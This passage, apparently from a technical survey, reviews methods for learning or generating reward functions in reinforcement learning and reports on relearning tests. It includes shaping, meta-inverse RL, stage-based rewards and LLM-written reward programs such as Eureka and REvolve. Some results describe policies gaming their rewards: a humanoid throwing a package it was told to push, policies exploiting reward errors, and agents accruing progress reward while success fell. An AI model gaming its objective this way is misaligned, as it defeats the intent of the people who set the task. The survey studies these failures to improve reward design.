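*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) includes an experiment with DIAYN, an older method for finding diverse skills. A network learns to predict which option is running from the current state, and each option's reward is the probability the network assigns to it. Options therefore learn to visit different states. In two MiniHack environments, which are based on a dungeon game, an agent with these rewards learned more slowly than one with option rewards supplied in advance, but it reached a similar final score and did much better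 than a flat agent. One of its options trained on the task reward, so the agent did not depend on the diversity rewards alone.

In *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026), the agent chooses subgoals by their novelty and trains a classifier to recognise each one. The classifier provides the option's reward and determines when the option ends. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes each option's reward with a fixed formula. Unlike MODAC, neither design needs a collection of related training tasks to start.

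MODAC is also hard to build on because its code depended on proprietary software that Veeriah and colleagues could not release. Anyone who wants to run the missing relearning test must first rebuild the agent from the published pseudocode.

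## Reward priors and shaping functions learned across tasks

MODAC's option rewards start as random networks and take millions of frames to become useful. If tasks are related, an agent could start each task with a reward learned from earlier ones, then adjust it. Researchers have learned these initial rewards from value estimates, demonstrations, and records of success and failure. The outer loop usually measures how well the reward fits these data rather than how well a new agent learns from it, so the relearning tests matter more than usual.

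### Why potential-based shaping is safe

Reward shaping adds a bonus to the task's reward to speed up learning. A bad bonus can change which behaviour is best, as the reward for every move did in the six-cell corridor. Ng, Harada and Russell described a safe form in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′.

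Suppose a task has two ordinary states, A and B, and an end state E, with γ = 0.9. From A, the agent can go straight to E for a reward of 1, or go to B for no reward and then to E for a reward of 2. The detour has the higher discounted return. Now add a misleading potential that favours A over B, with Φ(A) = 5, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(E) = 0.

| Route | Original return | Total shaping | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
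| A → E | 1 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |
| A → B → E | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | (0.9 − 5) + 0.9 × (0 − 1) = −5 | −3.2 |

Both routes lose 5, the potential of the starting state, so the detour is still better by 0.8. The potential of B cancels out because the agent gains it on arrival and loses it on departure. The same happens with every intermediate state on a longer route.

In tasks with finite episodes, the end state needs a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. If Φ(E) were 10, shaping would add 9 to the direct route's return and only 8.1 to the detour's, because the detour arrives a step later. The shaped returns would be 5 and 4.9, so the agent would wrongly prefer the direct route. The potential may change during training without breaking the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

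The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how fast an agent finds it. The most helpful potential is V*, the return that the best policy would earn from each state. In the example, V*(A) = 1.8 and V*(B) = 2. With these potentials, going straight to E gives a shaped reward of −0.8, while each step of the detour gives 0. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) shows that, in general, the best action has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every other action has a negative one. The agent can then recognise a mistake without waiting for later rewards.

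### Learning the potential from other tasks

Finding V* for a new task means solving most of the task, so Zou and colleagues estimate it from related tasks. Earlier methods by Konidaris and Barto, and by Snel and Whiteson, learned values for each training task and then fitted one potential to all of them. Where values differ between tasks, this potential averages them and may suit none of the tasks.

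Zou and colleagues use MAML to find a potential that adapts quickly. Their network estimates the value of each action as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max A(s, ·)

where V(s) serves as the potential and A(s, a) compares the actions. For each training task, the inner loop takes one Q-learning step from the shared parameters θ to task-specific parameters φ. In the 2019 version, the outer loop moves the shared network's predictions towards those of the adapted networks. Zou, Ren and colleagues, in *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning* (2021), changed the outer objective to the Q-learning error that remains after the step, which favours starting points that a single step can improve. Neither version trains an agent on the shaped reward during meta-training.

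The researchers tested the result in two ways. In the adaptation test, a new agent starts with the whole network, including A, and keeps updating both parts, so it inherits a policy as well as a potential. In the shaping-only test, a new agent starts from random weights while the potential stays frozen, which makes this a test of relearning.

The 2019 experiments used CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to balance a pole for up to 200 steps. Pole lengths ranged from 0.25 to 5, and the test used 40 new lengths. With adaptation, the median agent reached the maximum score after four updates. An agent that started with the same network but trained without shaping needed eight, so shaping helped even when the agent inherited a policy.

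In the shaping-only test, a new Q-learning agent reached the maximum score with the learned potential, but an agent without it did not in the same training time. The potential also helped DDPG agents, which applied continuous forces instead of a fixed push left or right. Without shaping, their scores at first fell below 25. Like the learned reward in Random ABC, the potential worked with a new algorithm and new actions, and here the physics varied too.

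The 2021 paper adds CoinRun, a platform game that the agent sees as pixels, with 2,000 levels for training and 1,000 others for testing. Agents learned fastest with the learned potential on CartPole, grid mazes and CoinRun, both with adaptation and with shaping only. In the mazes, it also beat potentials based on the straight-line or grid distance to the goal, which ignore walls. With random potentials, which have the same guarantee, the median agent earned no reward over the same number of updates.

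Zou and colleagues also report that their method beat a lifetime-trained intrinsic reward of the kind in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*. But they gave every method the same amount of meta-training, and the intrinsic reward caught up with much more. The comparison therefore shows only that the potential takes less experience to learn. The potential is also easier to learn because it supplements the task's reward, while the intrinsic reward replaces it. All the test tasks were variations of the training tasks, and Zou and colleagues doubt that the method would generalise across tasks as different as pushing, sliding and pressing.

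Their potential requires every task to describe its states in the same way. *HMRL* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2020) relaxes this requirement by translating the states of different environments into shared coordinates, such as the positions of the agent and its target on a small map. Agents with the full method learned faster than several meta-learning baselines in simple hallways and mazes. The transfer tests carried over a policy along with the potential, so they give little evidence about the potential itself. They do suggest how a safe potential can still mislead agents. On a new hallway map, the unadapted potential was highest at a point away from the target, and agents with a first-person view tended to head toward that point.

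*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes the guarantee of potential-based shaping. It learns a shaping function for training language models and uses a penalty to keep the function close to the potential-based form. The paper reports that the remaining deviation is negligible, but this was measured in its own training run, not proved.

### Inferring a reward from a few demonstrations

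Shaping adds to an existing task reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from expert demonstrations. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the method needs a further assumption. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert follows a path τ with return R(τ) with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)). A path with a return of 2 is then about 2.7 times as likely as one with a return of 1. The learner searches for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. It computes which states an agent with the current reward would visit, then raises the reward in states the expert visits more often than the agent and lowers it in states the expert visits less often.

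With only a few demonstrations, a neural network can fit the expert's path without learning why the expert took it. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this with MandRIL, which applies MAML to the reward. For each training task, it divides the demonstrations into two sets. The inner loop adapts the shared reward parameters θ to the first set:

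φ = θ − α∇L₁(θ)

The loss L₁ is low when the reward makes the first set of demonstrations probable. The outer loop then changes the shared reward parameters θ to reduce the same kind of loss for the adjusted parameters φ on the second set. The shared reward therefore has to explain the second set well after a small adjustment to the first. MandRIL trains with one inner step, but on new tasks its results kept improving with up to 20 steps.

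The first experiment used navigation tasks seen from above, in which the agent had to reach one object, avoid two others and keep to a preferred type of ground. Xu and colleagues adapted the reward to demonstrations on one map, then tested it on a new map with the objects rearranged. MandRIL did much better than the alternatives when demonstrations were scarce, even with objects that had not appeared in training. A reward trained from scratch matched it at about 20 demonstrations.

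The second experiment took place in simulated houses seen from the agent's viewpoint. The agent had to find an object or place, or pick up an object and carry it somewhere. There were 1,004 training tasks, 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 tasks in unseen houses. These are the success rates with five demonstrations per task:

| Reward | Find, same houses | Carry, same houses | Find, unseen houses | Carry, unseen houses |
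|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL before adaptation | 35.3% | 6.0% | 34.6% | 4.3% |
| Pre-trained on all tasks, then adapted | 83.7% | 37.3% | 89.7% | 38.3% |
| Trained from scratch | 87.9% | 42.4% | 89.9% | 48.1% |
| MandRIL after adaptation | 90.7% | 52.3% | 91.0% | 56.3% |

MandRIL helped most with carrying, the harder task. Ordinary pre-training was worse than starting from scratch, which supports Zou and colleagues' objection to averaging over tasks. The paper also reports an overall success rate of 82.6% for MandRIL in unseen houses, but its rates on the two tasks average only about 80% when weighted by the task mix that the other rows imply. That is still higher than the 76.5% from scratch.

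Only the starting parameters of the reward carried over to the new tasks. Xu and colleagues then computed the best policy for each adapted reward, which requires knowing how the environment responds to every action. The test shows that the rewards describe the right behaviour, but not that an agent could learn that behaviour from them by trial and error.

### PEMIRL and changed dynamics

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, ran that kind of test. In their method, PEMIRL, the reward network's weights stay fixed on a new task. A second network watches one demonstration and infers a hidden variable m, a short list of numbers that might represent the goal's position. The reward takes m as an input:

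f = r(s, m) + γh(s′, m) − h(s, m)

The last two terms are potential-based shaping, with h as the potential. This leaves r free to represent the goal.

PEMIRL learns from demonstrations of a mix of tasks, without task labels. A classifier built from f and the current policy learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's, while the policy learns to make its steps look like the expert's. The reward could ignore m and average over all the tasks, so the objective includes a term that makes m recoverable from the behaviour the reward produces. In an ablation on a maze, removing this term lowered the average return of new policies from −14.13 to −39.24.

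For the main test, Yu and colleagues gave PEMIRL a demonstration and then changed the environment. In a maze task, they moved a barrier from the left to the right, so copying the demonstrated route no longer worked. In the other task, they shortened and disabled two legs of a simulated ant, which had to find a new way to walk. They then trained new policies in the changed environments, using the reward inferred from the demonstration and keeping it fixed.

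| What carried over | Maze return | Ant return |
|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL's policy | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| Reward from AIRL, a method for single tasks | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| Classifier from Meta-InfoGAIL, used as a reward | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| PEMIRL's reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert, for comparison | −5.37 | 331.17 |

These results are good evidence that a reward can still be useful when a policy fails. In the maze, both the goal and the position of the barrier were new. The ant experiment had only two tasks, walking forwards and backwards, so it tested a new body but not a new goal. In the maze, new policies needed 5.4 million steps with the learned reward, compared with 4 million with the true reward. With the ant, they needed 18 million steps, compared with 15 million.

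Learning the reward also took a lot of training, about 32 million steps for the maze, and PEMIRL had to interact with the training environments. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, point out that a robotics team may have recordings of related tasks but no way to recreate the rooms where they took place. They retested PEMIRL on nine navigation and robot-arm tasks with a fixed amount of training, and it succeeded only 11.0% of the time on average. They attribute this to how much meta-training it takes to prepare for a single new task.

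Liu and Zhang's own method, MPG, averaged 81.2%. It needs a few demonstrations of the new task, recordings of related tasks, and practice in the new environment. One part of its reward scores how closely a step resembles expert behaviour for the demonstrated task, and the other rewards the agent for getting closer to states that the expert visited. The reward keeps changing as the policy learns, so the 81.2% measures the final policies rather than a frozen reward. In the same comparison, DVD, which trains a reward on the demonstrations before using it for reinforcement learning, averaged 14.6%. Liu and Zhang say the policies exploited errors in the reward.

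### DrS and rewards for reuse

The Meta-InfoGAIL row in the table illustrates a general problem with using such classifiers as rewards. Once the policy imitates the expert well, the classifier can't distinguish them and scores both at about one half, which gives a new agent no useful reward signal. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) avoids this by training classifiers to separate successful attempts from failures, a difference that remains however good the policy becomes.

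DrS also divides a task into stages. Opening a cabinet door, for example, consists of reaching the handle, pulling the door open, and holding it still. The designer writes a simple test for each stage, and a separate classifier Dₖ learns to distinguish attempts that got past stage k from those that did not. The reward for reaching state s′ in stage k is

R(s′) = k + ⅓ tanh(Dₖ(s′))

The tanh function outputs values between −1 and 1, so rewards lie between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1 and between 1.67 and 2.33 in stage 2. Progress within a stage can raise the reward, but the next stage always gives a higher one.

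Mu and colleagues learned a reward for each of three families of simulated robot tasks, then froze it and trained new policies from scratch on objects that had not appeared in training. The numbers of objects were:

| Task family | Objects for learning the reward | New objects in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and move it | 74 | 1,600 |
| Turn a tap | 10 | 50 |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 |

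In all three families, the new policies learned faster and performed better than policies that received only the stage number as a reward. For moving objects and turning taps, they did about as well as policies trained on hand-written rewards. Policies trained with two older reward-learning methods never succeeded. This is one of the largest relearning tests in the field, but it mainly varied the shapes of the objects. Mu and colleagues suggest that a reward, unlike a policy, could transfer between two-fingered and three-fingered grippers, but their main tests did not change the robot.

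Results depended heavily on the number of stages. With two stages instead of three, new policies took longer to learn to move objects, and with a single stage they failed. The exact definition of each stage mattered less. Counting an object as "placed" within 10 cm of its goal instead of 2.5 cm made little difference. Designers can therefore replace a complicated reward with a few yes-or-no tests, but those tests have to run throughout training on every new task.

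The methods differ considerably in what a new task must provide:

| Method | What carries over | What the new task must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, shaping only | A potential | The task's own reward |
| Zou and colleagues, with adaptation | A potential and a policy | The task's own reward |
| MandRIL | Starting parameters for a reward | A few demonstrations and known dynamics |
| PEMIRL | A reward and a network that infers the task | One demonstration |
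| DrS | A reward for each stage | Tests that identify the current stage |

### General reward models for robots

Since late 2025, robotics researchers have worked on reward models that each cover many kinds of task. Most use vision-language models, which process images and text, to judge a robot's progress. These models are appealing because, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a signal at the end of a task cannot show whether the robot's current movement is helping or undoing earlier work. According to *Dream2Reward* (2026), they learn mainly from progress labels, comparisons between attempts, and examples of failure. This makes them closer to DrS than to methods whose outer loop scores trained policies.

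Some learned reward models still have to be adapted to each new task. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) adapts a general model with one demonstration, then converts its output into a shaping reward designed to leave the best policy unchanged. *TOPReward* (2026) needs no training on the new task. Its scores helped fine-tune policies for six tasks on a real robot arm, and on some hard tasks success rose from 7 out of 10 attempts with plain imitation to 10 out of 10. These experiments improved existing policies, which is easier than teaching a new one from scratch.

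Other methods reduce the need for hand-written stages. *SARM2* (2026) recognises 21 basic actions, such as pouring and pulling, that recur across tasks, whereas its predecessor needed new labels and retraining for each task. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the stages in unlabelled expert videos.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) learns from a mixture of good and bad attempts instead of expert demonstrations. Its model estimates the probability that the robot will eventually succeed from its current state. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, this probability is the value of the state under the policy that made the attempts. The potential that Zou and colleagues use is also a state value, but they aim for the value under the best policy.

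## Language models that write reward functions

A reward model that judges a robot's progress from images has to run at every step of training. A language model can instead write the reward function once, as a short program that computes the reward from the simulator's variables, such as the distance between a gripper and a door handle. An outer loop then improves the program:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and writes several reward programs.
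2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each program.
3. A separate score measures how well each policy does the task.
4. The language model receives the best program and a report on its training, and writes revised versions.

The loop addresses the same optimal reward problem as the evolutionary searches over numerical rewards, but a language model proposes the candidate rewards. A meta-learned reward picks up knowledge shared across tasks by training on many of them, while the loop gets that knowledge from the text and code the language model was trained on beforehand. The search doesn't change the language model, which usually has to write a new reward for each task.

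### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, automated the whole loop with GPT-4. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calls their method, Eureka, the "canonical instance" of its kind. The prompt contains general advice on writing rewards and the environment's source code, without any existing reward. GPT-4 writes 16 programs per round, and each program must return its components, such as a bonus for speed and a penalty for falling, as separate values. After training, GPT-4 receives the best program and a record of each component and the task score throughout training. A component that hardly changed, for example, may need a different scale. Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches, or 400 candidate programs in total, per environment.

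Eureka was tested on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from the Isaac Gym simulator, and 20 required two robot hands to work together. Each final reward was used to train five new PPO policies, so this was a relearning test with the same task and algorithm. Eureka matched or beat the rewards written by the benchmarks' designers on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. Those 24 tasks are 83% of the total, which is also the paper's figure for how often Eureka outperforms human experts, so that figure seems to include ties. The average normalised improvement was 52%.

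The benchmarks' designers had tuned the PPO settings to the human-written rewards, which favoured those rewards. But Eureka could try at least 80 reward programs on each task and keep the best, while the comparison used a single human-written reward.

The feedback helped. Two rounds of 16 programs produced better rewards than 32 programs written without feedback, and leaving the component values out of the report lowered the average Isaac score by 28.6%. Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones.

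Eureka's most striking result, a simulated hand that spins a pen, also depended on transferring a policy. Ma and colleagues first trained a policy to turn the pen to random positions, then trained the same policy to spin the pen. A policy trained from scratch on the spinning reward could not complete a single cycle.

### People as judges

Eureka needs a program that scores finished policies. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) argue in *REvolve* that for a task like driving well, such a program may be as hard to write as the reward. Ma and colleagues had already tried replacing the training report with a person's comments on a running humanoid. The resulting humanoid was slower than the one Eureka had optimised for speed, but 15 of 20 viewers preferred it.

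In REvolve, people also provide the score. They watch pairs of 30- to 40-second videos, choose the better behaviour and tick boxes for what they liked or disliked. The Elo system, which is used to rank chess players, turns these choices into a score for each policy. Eureka keeps only the best program after each round, whereas REvolve maintains 13 groups of programs. GPT-4 either changes one component of an existing reward or combines the best components of two. A new reward joins its group if its score is at least the group's average.

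Hazra and colleagues used REvolve for simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. New judges ranked its policies above those from Eureka on all three tasks, even when Eureka received the same kind of human feedback. In driving, REvolve's Elo score was 1,575, compared with 1,586 for a human driver, 1,499 for Eureka and 1,397 for an expert-written reward. Each result comes from only two random seeds.

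Hazra and colleagues then froze the best driving rewards and trained policies from scratch in two new environments, one with a different landscape and one with heavier traffic. The table gives the score from a hand-written measure of driving quality, and the average number of steps driven.

| Driver | New landscape: score | Steps out of 1,500 | Heavier traffic: score | Steps out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
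| Policy trained on the expert reward | 0.71 | 710 | 0.48 | 71 |
| Policy trained on Eureka's reward | 0.73 | 759 | 0.57 | 99 |
| Policy trained on REvolve's reward | 0.86 | 1,146 | 0.68 | 135 |
| Human | 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 1,000 |

REvolve's reward therefore still helped new learners when the environment changed. In heavier traffic, REvolve's score was close to the human driver's, but its policy lasted only 135 steps. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the policy's vision system sometimes missed oncoming cars, which a better reward would not fix.

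### Feedback from video and demonstrations

A policy can also pass a test of success while ignoring part of the instruction. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used Eureka to train a humanoid to walk up to a package and push it to a target. The humanoid threw the package to the target instead. This counted as a success, and Eureka's numerical reports did not show the problem.

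The RDA method uses GPT-5, which can process images. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with one component for each. After training, it receives videos of the policy, rates performance on each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the rating. It then revises both the subtasks and the code. In the package task, the robot leaned on the box with its torso under one early policy. The revised program multiplied the reward for pushing by the contact strength of the weaker hand, so the robot had to use both hands to earn it.

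On 12 tabletop tasks, RDA succeeded 90% of the time and Eureka 87%. On four humanoid tasks, RDA succeeded 42% of the time, slightly less than Eureka, but followed the instructions better, with an average rating of 0.70 out of 1 compared with Eureka's 0.47. Policies trained with hand-written rewards succeeded only 8% of the time and were rated 0.25. These ratings come from GPT-4.1, which may miss the same errors as the model whose feedback shaped the rewards. RDA can also start each round from the best policy so far, as GERS does, so earlier rewards may account for some of the final policy's performance.

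RDA had trouble when subtasks conflicted. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations instead of a score. A language model writes a program that should give higher rewards to states from expert behaviour than to states from random behaviour. The model then receives examples that the program gets wrong and corrects the code. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, this search requires no policy training.

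GRACE produced a single reward program for 20 BabyAI levels from eight demonstrations per task. The program takes the instruction as an input, and a policy trained on it succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for a policy trained on the true reward. GAIL, an imitation method, reached 31% with 2,000 demonstrations per task. Separate rewards for individual levels sometimes did much worse than the true reward. On a new level where the agent has to open the door that matches a key, GRACE's reward led to 35% success and the true reward to 79%. Some candidate programs for another level ignored the order in which the agent had to open two doors. GRACE also did poorly on a simulated humanoid, perhaps because language models are bad at interpreting long lists of numbers.

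### Writing the observations as well as the reward

A good reward may be of little use if the agent's observations leave out information it needs. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write two programs together, one that turns the simulator's state into the agent's observations and one that computes the reward. Their method, LIMEN, tries 30 pairs of programs. It keeps an archive of pairs that differ in the number of observations and the complexity of the reward, so that the search does not keep refining a single design.

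Jaswal and colleagues trained ten new policies on the best pair of reward and observations for each of five tasks. They also ran searches that changed only the reward or only the observations. In a grid world where the agent had to put one object next to another, searching over both led to 99% success and searching over rewards alone to 19%. On a longer task across several rooms, the figures were 85% and 1%. Changing the reward could not make up for the default observations, which did not describe how objects related to each other.

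The opposite happened when a robot arm had to follow a moving point. The success rate was zero when only the observations were changed, 70% when only the reward was changed, and 45% when both were changed. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the joint search made the observations too complicated. Searching over both was not always the best approach, but it was the only one that didn't fail almost completely on at least one task.

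They also froze the best observation and reward programs for two robots and used them to train new policies under changed conditions. When pushes against a four-legged robot became twice as strong, its success rate fell from 50.3% to 17.8%. A robot arm's success rate fell from 53.9% to 45.1% when its target moved 1.5 times as fast. The changes made the tasks harder, so without a new program search under the changed conditions, it is unclear how much of the decline was due to the programs.

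### Progress functions and unseen tasks

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, avoid the search. GPT-4o divides a task into subtasks and writes two functions. One identifies the current subtask from the state s, and the other, Φ(s), measures overall progress. The reward is

R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + bonus for success

The first two terms are potential-based shaping. Its guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode, but a progress function is normally highest then. The policy also receives a short description of the current subtask, such as "grasp object".

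On two robot-arm tasks, lifting a peg upright and picking an object out of a hole, the method succeeded nearly every time, while the other methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues used progress itself as the reward, policies collected more and more reward while their success rate fell. An agent can probably earn such a reward by staying in a nearly finished state, much as the pacing agent in the corridor was rewarded for every move. Shaping gives no extra reward for staying in the same state.

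Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on unseen Meta-World tasks. They trained one policy to open a tap, then tested it on closing a drawer, pressing a button and pressing a coffee machine's button. They trained another to pick up and place an object, then tested it on four tasks, including closing a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. Performance fell on the unseen tasks, but by less than with the other methods. Performance dropped much further without the subtask descriptions.

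These tests transferred the trained policy, not the reward. Each test task also came with its own subtask descriptions, so the old policy benefited from the language model's knowledge of the new task. They therefore do not show whether the progress function from one task could be used to train a new policy on another.

### Separate rewards for the manager and the worker

All the methods so far produce one reward for a single policy. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) produce separate rewards for a manager and its worker. People often give instructions about both levels, such as which item to fetch next and what to avoid on the way.

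They assume that a set of options already exists, along with an extrinsic reward for the whole task and a reward for completing each subtask. The language model adds one term at each level:

r_H(o⁻, s, o) = R(s, o) + r̃_H(o⁻, s, o)

r_L(s, o, a) = p(s, o, a) + r̃_L(s, o, a)

The first line is the manager's reward for choosing option o in state s after finishing option o⁻, where R is the expected extrinsic reward while option o runs. The second line is the worker's reward for action a during option o, where p is the reward for progress on the subtask. The language model writes r̃_H and r̃_L.

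Qian and colleagues prove that these rewards can express instructions that an ordinary "flat" reward r̃(s, a) cannot. Suppose a robot has to carry apples and eggs to a sink, alternating between the two. After delivering one of each, it should fetch an apple next if the egg came last, and an egg if the apple came last. The state is the same in both cases, with one apple and one egg in the sink, so a flat reward must give any action the same reward in both. The manager's reward can differ between them because o⁻ records the last delivery. A flat reward could also differ if the designer added the last delivery to the state.

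The worker's reward has a similar advantage. If the robot should avoid a stool only when fetching or delivering an egg, the reward for a step past the stool has to depend on the current errand.

In L2HR, GPT-4o writes eight candidate reward functions for each level of the hierarchy, and a filter removes programs that contain errors or use unavailable variables. L2HR first trains workers on the remaining candidates and keeps the workers that complete their subtasks. It then trains managers to use these workers and keeps the manager-worker pairs that earn enough extrinsic reward. L2HR does not revise the rewards after training, and its selection does not use any measure of how well the agent follows the instructions.

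Qian and colleagues used three simulated tasks and repeated the procedure three times, for 24 candidates per condition:

- In Rescue World, the agent should deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the next, and keep out of dangerous areas while carrying anything.
- In iTHOR, a simulated home, the agent has to alternate between apples and eggs and avoid a stool on egg errands.
- In Kitchen, the agent has to chop salad ingredients in a given order. The workers were fixed, so the language model wrote only the manager's reward.

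The table shows how many policies got the highest possible score for following each instruction, and for the task and instructions together.

| Task | Added reward | Manager's instruction | Worker's instruction | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | None | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescue World | Flat | 12.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Rescue World | Separate | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
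| iTHOR | Flat | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| iTHOR | Separate | 87.5% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | None | 0% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen | Flat | 10% | – | 10% |
| Kitchen | Separate | 92.9% | – | 92.9% |

Kitchen is the most informative comparison because a flat reward can express the chopping order there. However, the program has to determine from coordinates which ingredient the agent is chopping, and only one flat candidate did so correctly. The manager's reward can refer directly to the option "chop onion". Separate rewards are therefore easier for a language model to write, even where they are not necessary.

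The flat programs in the other two tasks often referred to variables that did not exist or guessed the last delivery from the agent's position. In iTHOR, they penalised the agent for being near the stool only when it picked up or put down an egg, so it did not learn to avoid the stool on the way.

The percentages for flat and separate rewards leave out candidates whose policies failed the task. In Rescue World, the figures for separate rewards imply that 13 policies completed the task and nine of them got full marks. Nine out of 24 candidates is about 38%, so a user would still need the filter and several attempts.

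Thirty people also rated videos from Rescue World and Kitchen from 1 to 5. Agents with separate rewards scored 4.76 for delivering one type of supply at a time and 4.47 for chopping in the right order, while agents with flat rewards scored 2.42 and 1.70. Both got similar ratings for avoiding dangerous areas, an instruction that a flat reward can express easily.

### What carries over to a new task

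Eureka used the same general prompt for all 29 tasks, but most of the useful knowledge is in the language model. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Its method keeps a store of useful pieces of reward code and reuses them in later rounds. On three test tasks, removing the store lowered average performance to 73% of the full method's, while replacing the language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the older GPT-4o lowered it to 41%. The store starts empty for each task, so it carries nothing from one task to the next.

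The reward code itself has passed relearning tests only under a narrow range of conditions. REvolve's driving reward worked in new driving environments, and LIMEN's programs remained partly useful when forces or speeds changed. GRACE's shared program covers 20 levels, but the search that produced it used demonstrations from all of them. None of these studies froze a reward program and used it to train a new policy on a new class of task. Such a test would often be impossible because the code refers to variables such as fingertip positions, which a flying robot doesn't have.

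### The cost of a search

The cost of a search usually recurs with every new task.

| Method | Policies trained during the search for one task |
|---|---|
| Eureka | 400 (5 searches × 5 rounds × 16 programs) |
| REvolve | 112 (7 rounds × 16 programs) |
| LIMEN | Up to 90 (30 pairs × 3 policies) |
| MLREF | 81 (3 searches × 9 rounds × 3 programs) |
| RDA | 20 or 40 (5 rounds × 4 or 8 programs) |
| Progress Reward Model | None |

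The amount of computation these training runs need varies greatly. One round of REvolve's driving experiment used 16 graphics processors for about 50 hours, so seven rounds took about 5,600 processor-hours. A full LIMEN search took one to three processor-hours in the grid worlds and six to seven hours for the robots, and the language model cost another $3 to $11. Using fewer candidates saves computation but can make the results worse. On two of RDA's tasks, average success fell from 100% with eight candidates per round to 20% with one.

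More elaborate searches do not always find better rewards. Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and *RF-Agent* (2026), which explores a tree of reward programs, using about 80 training runs for each method. MLREF had the highest average score on both groups of tasks, but Eureka had the best result on eight of the 17 tasks, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three.

A search can also pick a reward that scored well by luck. LIMEN's best programs for the robot arm scored 67% during the search, based on three policies. Ten new policies trained on the same programs for the same number of steps averaged 45%.

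## Why a learned reward can fail to train a new policy

LIMEN's best programs for the robot arm did worse when the researchers used them to train new policies. Studies of learned rewards often skip this test and instead report the score of the policy that trained while the reward was still changing. That policy can do well even if the final reward is useless for training a new one.

### What the relearning test adds

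A relearning test trains a new policy from scratch on the final, frozen reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) calls this new policy the relearner and uses "sampler" for the policy that trained alongside the reward.

A new agent has a harder task than the original one because it trains only on the final version of the reward. Suppose the original agent in the six-cell corridor stores a policy instead of planning. The outer loop first rewards it for reaching cell 3. Once the agent does this reliably, the outer loop rewards it for reaching cell 5 instead, and the agent soon finds the food. A new agent that trains on the final reward gets nothing for its first three moves toward cell 5 and may never reach it.

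A relearner also visits more of the environment than the sampler, because it begins by acting at random. The sampler soon stops visiting places where it does badly, so errors in the reward there no longer affect it, but they do affect the relearner.

A test can fail because of the learning algorithm rather than the learned reward. Training another new policy on the true reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps, helps to identify the cause.

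### Better samplers, worse relearners

McKinney and colleagues learned rewards from preferences. A labeller compared pairs of short clips of the sampler's behaviour, and a network learned a reward that made the labeller's choices probable. The sampler then trained on the updated reward and produced new clips to compare. The labeller was a program that usually preferred the clip with more true reward.

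The first experiment used the simulated half-cheetah. The researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward. Samplers that trained longer earned more true reward, but their relearners earned less.

With 8 million steps of training, most clips showed good running, while the clips from 1 million steps ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues think the reward from the longer run failed because it was trained on too few examples of bad behaviour to guide an untrained policy. The experiment changed the clips only by changing the length of training, so it cannot separate the effect of the clips from other effects of longer training.

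The second experiment used a 20 × 20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside half. The researchers calculated the relearner's policy directly from the reward, so poor exploration could not cause a bad result. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The samplers had spent little time in the outside half, and the network sometimes wrongly gave high rewards to cells there.

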